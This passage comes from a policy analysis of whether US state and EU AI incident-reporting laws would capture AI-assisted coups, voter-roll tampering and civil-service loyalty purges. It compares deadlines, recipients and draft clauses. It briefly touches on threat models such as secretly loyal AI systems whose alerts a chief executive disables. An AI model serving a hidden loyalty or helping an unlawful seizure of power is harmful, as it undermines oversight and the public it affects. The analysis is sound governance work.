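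California's Office of Emergency Services is part of the governor's office, according to a bill summary on CalMatters' legislative database. The governor appoints and can dismiss its director. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, New York's new office reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor can also dismiss. If a governor's staff were subverting the governor's re-election race, a developer that reported it would be sending the report to the governor's subordinates.

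Illinois has the best arrangement of the three states because its attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, receives the same reports as the emergency agency, whose head the governor appoints. California and New York also elect their attorneys general, but developers there don't report to them. A covered employee in California can report to either the attorney general or a federal authority, so she can avoid a compromised recipient. A developer can't choose where to send its required report, but it can send an extra copy elsewhere.

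Someone who seizes power in Washington would at least not control the state agencies, but this doesn't help if California or Illinois has let developers report under a federal regime instead.

In the EU, the AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and without bias, but it doesn't guarantee their heads a fixed term, and a member state may choose a body inside a ministry. Data-protection authorities, the default supervisors of election systems, have much stronger protection. Their members can lose office early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data-protection commissioner's term early, but the ruling came more than two years after the commissioner had gone.

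No such guarantee covers employment tools. A government that used a loyalty scorer to purge its civil service could lawfully have put its labour ministry in charge of supervising such tools, and that ministry might itself have been purged.

The AI Office is harder for a national plotter to control than a national authority, because it belongs to the European Commission, whose members are not allowed to take instructions from any government. But a captured national authority could fail to pass on the reports it receives, and the Commission would have no way of noticing. If the AI Office passes a developer's report to the member state concerned, the plotters might also learn from it which of their accounts the developer had found.

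The Whistleblower Directive is the only one of these rules that explicitly addresses a compromised authority. It normally expects an employee to report to an authority before going public, but she can go straight to the press if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer or taking part in the breach, or that there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The American laws protect disclosures only to officials and superiors, with one possible exception. A new paragraph in the Illinois Whistleblower Act forbids retaliation for disclosing a violation of the AI act. Unlike the neighbouring paragraphs on an employer's misconduct, it does not specify a recipient, so an employee could argue that it covers disclosures to a journalist.

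### Who else sees a report

In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general "may transmit" a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. CalMatters wrote that reports will be shared with legislators and the governor, but the statute only permits this. Before sharing a report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

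California's list of recipients has gaps that matter for seizures of power. It leaves out foreign governments and the counties, which run the state's elections but aren't state agencies. If a Californian company's model helped a coup abroad, the state could pass the report to the federal government but has no express power to warn the country concerned. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include a county and perhaps an embassy.

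The public can't obtain the reports, because all three states exempt them from disclosure. Secrecy is sensible because a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed, and companies are franker when competitors can't read what they write. But if the agency does nothing, no journalist or opposition politician can find out by asking. Legislators learn of a report if somebody chooses to send it to them. California's exemption also covers reports by employees. The Illinois act exempts employee reports made "under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 is unrelated. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it could leave an employee's report open to a records request unless another exemption applies.

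Each state will publish anonymised annual summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, and *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's official page for filing incident reports, doesn't yet list one. New York's are due from 2028 and Illinois' from 2029. New York must send its summary to the governor and to the majority and minority leaders of both legislative chambers, so the opposition will get a copy. If there are only a few incidents in a year, an anonymised summary may contain little more than how many there were.

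### Deadlines and the speed of coups

Under Powell and Thyne's seven-day test, a coup that begins on 1 June counts as successful on 8 June. The table shows the last day for reporting an incident in such a coup, assuming the incident is reportable everywhere.

| Deadline | Developer learns of the incident on 1 June | Developer learns of it on 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, disrupted infrastructure (2 days) | 3 June | 7 June |
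| New York and Illinois (72 hours) | 4 June | 8 June |
| EU Code of Practice, cyberattack (5 days) | 6 June | 10 June |
| California (15 days) | 16 June | 20 June |

The second column of dates is more realistic, because four days would be quick for the developer to hear of the coup, suspect that its model was involved, find the account and read the logs.

Many coups are over before any of these deadlines. The attempt in Turkey in July 2016 began on a Friday evening and had largely collapsed by the next morning. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late at night and lifted it about six hours later, after the National Assembly voted against it. The 24-hour American warning is the only comparably short deadline, and it applies only once a critical safety incident has happened and threatens somebody's life.

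Once it receives a report, a market surveillance authority in the EU has seven days to act, so even if a company reports within two days, the first official response might not come until the ninth day. But legislators mostly wanted reports so that officials could learn from incidents, and two weeks is soon enough for that. The deadlines are also maximums, so a company that wanted to help could call the police within the hour.

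Elections leave more time, but the vote has a fixed date. Suppose the company behind the roll-cleaning tool finds on 20 October that the tool has struck off 40,000 eligible voters, and the vote is on 1 November. If the tool were high-risk, the 15-day limit would expire on 4 November. A company that took as long as it could justify would report after the voters had been turned away.

The purge is slow enough for the deadlines to be useful, since it takes weeks to score 200,000 people and dismiss 12,000 of them. A report on the fifteenth day might arrive before most of the 12,000 had been dismissed. It would help them only if the authority that received it was willing to stop its own government.

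## Ways to make attempts to seize power reportable

Legislators could change which harms are reportable, what triggers the duty to report, or who receives the report. Forethought wants much more openness about how people use powerful AI, but it doesn't propose amending any incident-reporting law. The options below therefore combine its ideas with rules that already apply to other industries.

### A new harm category

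The most direct change would be to add the unlawful seizure of power, or the subversion of an election, to the harms these laws list. It would become a fifth point in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, or a fifth kind of critical safety incident in the American laws, and it would apply even if nobody died or lost property.

In the EU, adding a new harm to the law wouldn't be enough by itself, because an "incident or malfunctioning" must still lead to the harm. On the Commission's draft reading, a model that obeys a plotter has had neither, so the new text would also have to mention the use of AI systems, as the OECD's definition does. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a discussion of such definitions among 36 experts in London in December 2025. Some definitions cover only accidents and technical failures, while others include the deliberate misuse of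 a system that works properly, such as a deepfake used in a fraud. The summary recommends broad definitions based on harm, with compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses, though the experts reached no consensus.

Drafters would then have to choose between a general phrase and a list. Wei and Heim give examples of both failing. When it was unclear which safety documents American carmakers had to give their regulator, some denied that defects existed, and one later recalled vehicles for the same defects. Some states wrote a precise exemption for encrypted data into their data-breach laws, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

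A law could make serious breaches of Forethought's candidate rules for the legitimate use of AI reportable. The rules would require AI systems to follow the law, to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, and, in government, not to serve partisan interests. This would cover the purge case, because scoring officials for loyalty to the people in power serves a partisan interest even if a statute allows it. But Forethought calls the rules preliminary. It isn't clear how an AI system should interpret the law when rival parties make contradictory claims about it, and overly cautious rules would reduce productivity, making it easier for an ambitious leader to remove them.

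### A broader reading of fundamental rights

The European Commission could do part of this without new legislation, because its guidance on Article 73 is still a draft. The final version could say that an unlawful result is an incident even if the system works as intended, as two of the draft's examples already imply. That would largely settle that the purge case is reportable. The guidance could also say that the scale of an infringement includes everyone who relies on the affected institution, so that the removal of nine judges would qualify, and that the seriousness of an error in a voter roll depends on its effect on the vote.

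Guidance can't create an obligation under Union law where none exists, so a case about a national election would still depend mainly on data protection law. The guidance also covers only high-risk systems, which probably don't include the voter-roll tool. But under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list if they fall within an area already on the list and pose comparable risks. One of those areas is democratic processes, so software that maintains electoral rolls would be a reasonable addition.

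There is also a case against making one reporting duty cover everything. Wei and Heim found that most reporting systems in other industries don't handle both safety and rights, partly because people, not machines, used to cause most rights violations. An official who understands power stations may not know what to do with a report about dismissals. Either separate systems or a single system that sends each report to the right specialists would solve this.

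### Suspicion as the trigger

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act can require a report before any harm has occurred. A hosting service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that "a criminal offence involving a threat to the life or safety" of anyone has taken place, is under way or is likely. According to the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, the duty has applied to hosting services of every size since February 2024. The Act has no list of offences, so the company judges each case. The categories on the BKA's reporting form are terrorism, hate crime, sexual offences against children, trafficking, violence and "Other".

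Armed officers who plan to detain ministers threaten their safety, so Article 18 arguably already covers the coup case, even a week before the coup begins. However, it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, which is one that stores information at a user's request, because a chatbot also writes part of the conversation it stores. The European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026) describes a consultation that asked which national offences fall under Article 18, and the answers may lead to clearer guidance. The election and purge cases don't threaten anyone's life, so a reporting duty would have to cover a wider range of offences to include them.

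Banks have a similar duty to report suspicious transactions. In the United States, a bank generally has 30 days to report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. It must not tell the customer, and the law protects it from being sued for reporting. An AI company would benefit from the same protection. Secrecy would also matter, because closing the officers' account before telling anyone would warn them. But a 30-day deadline would be far too long for reporting a coup attempt.

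Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, argues against treating AI companies like banks, because chatbots receive enormous amounts of fictional, emotional and hypothetical talk about violence and their makers know little else about the users. The two cases do differ, since a suspicious prompt may only express a thought, whereas a suspicious transfer is something the customer has done.

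### What an event could have caused

The telephone operator in the coup case already has to apply such a test under the NIS2 Directive, which covers harm that an incident "has caused or is capable of causing" (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Besides disruption, the test covers financial loss and considerable damage to other people, including non-material damage. With that wording in the AI Act, the coup case would be reportable if the attack on the telephone network could have done irreversible damage, even though engineers restored service in 30 hours. An attack that the operator blocked might count too, and a lost vote might qualify as non-material damage.

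But the rule applies only after something has happened, so a similar rule for AI would cover soldiers who set out and turned back but not officers who were still drafting plans.

Wei and Heim give good reasons for reporting such near misses. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a system that covers only harmful incidents would miss most of those people could learn from. They also note broad agreement that people should not be penalized for reporting their own near misses.

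NIS2's timetable is also worth copying. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Under a similar timetable, an AI company could report an attack on a capital's telephones before it understood what the attackers wanted.

### Reports to several bodies at once

Forethought recommends sharing information about who uses advanced AI, for what, and with how much computing power. The recipients would include many of the AI company's employees, the executive branch, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes. Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. This would help when the plotters run the company, though a chief executive able to make an AI system secretly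 loyal could probably disable its alerts too.

The same list could apply to incident reports. If opposition legislators received them directly, a governor's staff couldn't suppress one. Companies may reasonably object to sending the same report to five places. Wei and Heim cite the American rules on cybersecurity incidents, under which 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. They contrast this with the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes a single report of an oil spill or railway accident and passes it to the right agencies.

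If a single office decides where reports go, people attempting to seize power could block reports by capturing that office. Automatically sending copies to every recipient would be safer.

Who receives the reports also matters. According to Wei and Heim, regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. The FAA avoided this problem by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its confidential reporting system, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar scheme for American railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of 800 companies, so a trusted recipient doesn't guarantee voluntary reporting.

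### Two sample clauses, tested

Both clauses below are invented illustrations. The harm clause would add a new category to the AI Act:

> *Illustration:* "Serious incident" also means any use or malfunctioning of an AI system that contributes to an unlawful attempt to take or keep governmental power, or to the unlawful exclusion of eligible voters from an election.

The suspicion clause follows Article 18, with different offences:

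> *Illustration:* A provider that has information leading it to suspect that a user is preparing or committing a crime against the constitution or a public election shall promptly inform the competent authority.

A fair test also needs innocent cases. In the first, a scholar asks a general-purpose model to simulate a coup in her own country, including orders, a plan to cut the telephones and an arrest list naming real ministers. In the second, a party wins an election, uses an AI system to review 4,000 political appointees and lawfully replaces 3,000 of them. The table assumes that the company has seen the relevant data.

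| Case | Harm clause | Suspicion clause |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | Yes | Yes, possibly before the arrests |
| Election: errors in the voter roll | Yes | No, unless officials meant to exclude voters |
| Election: false local accounts | Only if the campaign was unlawful | Only if the accounts were a crime |
| Purge | Probably not | Probably not |
| Scholar's simulation | No | Yes, wrongly |
| Lawful change of government | No, though a company might report it by mistake | No, though early drafts might look suspicious |

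The harm clause works well in the scholar's case because she isn't attempting anything. Its main fault is that it sets no minimum scale of harm. An electoral office that removes a living man from the electoral roll because he shares a dead man's name has unlawfully excluded a voter, and such mistakes are routine. A threshold of 1% of the electorate would filter them out, but in a country with eight million voters it would also filter out the 40,000 deletions in the election case. Comparing the number of deletions with the winning margin at the previous election would probably work better.

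The words "unlawful attempt" are also too broad. They would cover a governing party that exceeds campaign spending limits on AI-written leaflets, because it is trying to keep power by unlawful means. Legislators could limit the clause to serious crimes, force, falsified election results and the abuse of public office.

In the lawful change of government, suppose 40 of the 3,000 people replaced turn out to have legal protection from dismissal. The government would have broken employment law without trying to seize power, but a nervous company might report it anyway.

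Neither clause deals well with the purge, because the new government already holds power and the scoring may not be a crime. To a software company, replacing 3,000 appointees looks much like dismissing 12,000 civil servants. The differences lie in how the government chose whom to remove and whether the law protected them, which the fundamental-rights route or Forethought's rule against partisan use addresses better.

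The suspicion clause covers the scholar because her prompts look like the officers'. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez doubts that current technology can reliably separate fiction or research from real plans. Like Forethought, he would look for patterns over many sessions. The company could also ask the scholar who she is, but the officers could claim to be scholars.

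The clause's worst fault is that it depends on national criminal law. After a purge, the government could make organising resistance in the ministries a crime against the constitution. The company would then have to report dismissed civil servants who used its chatbot to plan a strike, but not the officials who scored them.

### Judging political legitimacy

Companies would object that they'd have to decide who rightfully governs. In a disputed succession, that could mean choosing between two presidents. Even when the facts are public, a court can take months to rule. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office four months after he declared martial law, and no company could have settled the legal question on the night of the declaration.

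A well-drafted reporting clause wouldn't require a company to decide who should be president. A company can recognise a plan to arrest ministers, cut telephone lines or falsify a vote count without making that judgement, just as a hosting service can report a threat without deciding whether anyone is guilty. It would help to list the reportable conduct and to state that a report is not an accusation. This approach works for coups and voter-roll tampering. It works less well for self-coups, in which a leader's actions may look like ordinary government until a court rules otherwise.

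### Watching users more closely

Canada has had this argument after a real failure to report. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user for violent content but didn't tell the police because it saw no "imminent" threat, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. In February 2026 the user killed eight people and wounded 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian privacy law allows companies to disclose such information but doesn't require it. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reported in September that the province had sued the company. Three days later, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the province's attorney general had asked the federal government to amend the criminal law.

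Lior (2026), in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, considers California's *Tarasoff* rule as a model. Since 1976, therapists there have had to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. Ministers on an arrest list are identifiable, but forty thousand voters on a roll are less clearly so, and nobody is threatening to hurt them. Lior also points out that a therapist sees dozens of patients, while AI companies have hundreds of millions of users and no clinical training.

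In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that mandatory reporting would encourage companies to watch their users, and that the same standard would presumably spread to emails and stored documents. He would rather require companies to publish their policies and judge them on whether they comply.

The usual reply is that Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies only to what a company already knows, and that the Act forbids any general obligation to monitor. AI companies also already look for abuse. But a duty limited to what companies already know would again favour those that search less, and legislators can't fully avoid both this problem and the pressure to monitor users. The objection counts heavily against the suspicion clause and much less against the harm clause, since a company can search for the relevant accounts after a coup or a spoiled election without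 having read everyone's messages beforehand.

### Flooding the authorities

If a company has 500 million users and its filter wrongly flags one in 100,000 as a coup plotter, it will produce 5,000 false reports. Even if the filter also found ten real plots, only about one report in 500 would be useful. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in 2023. Diab expects a similar reporting duty on AI companies to overwhelm police forces that are already short of staff.

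Human review before reporting would remove many of the false alarms, and OpenAI's staff discussed the Tumbler Ridge account before deciding whether to report it. Legislators could also require immediate reports only when there is evidence outside the chat, such as a military account, real addresses or working attack code, and let companies summarise the rest. NIS2 offers a model, since national authorities send ENISA anonymised summaries every three months. However, a stricter evidence requirement could miss real plots, because careful officers may give the model no more evidence than a novelist would.

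### Reports as a weapon against opponents

A duty to report threats to the constitution gives the government a list of people its suppliers find suspicious. A government that wanted to crush its opponents could use this list, and nervous companies would add more names to it. The danger is greatest where the government has already purged the police and prosecutors.

Sending reports to several bodies would let opposition legislators see how the government was using the information, but it would also spread accusations against innocent people more widely. A better safeguard would be to keep the warning separate from the person's name. Legislators could learn that someone had sought help with arrest plans, while a judge decided whether the police could learn that person's identity.

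A suspicion clause could also apply only to insiders, meaning people who use public office or military force, as Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup does. This would exclude strikers and protesters. Companies may not know whether a user holds office, so they would miss some plots, but that seems preferable to reporting dissidents to the people persecuting them.

Article 18 also says that a hosting service that can't tell which member state is concerned must inform the police where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency. A clause on seizures of power could extend this rule to cases where the suspects belong to the government that would normally receive the report. In the coup case, a company could then alert people outside the country while the officers were still at large.
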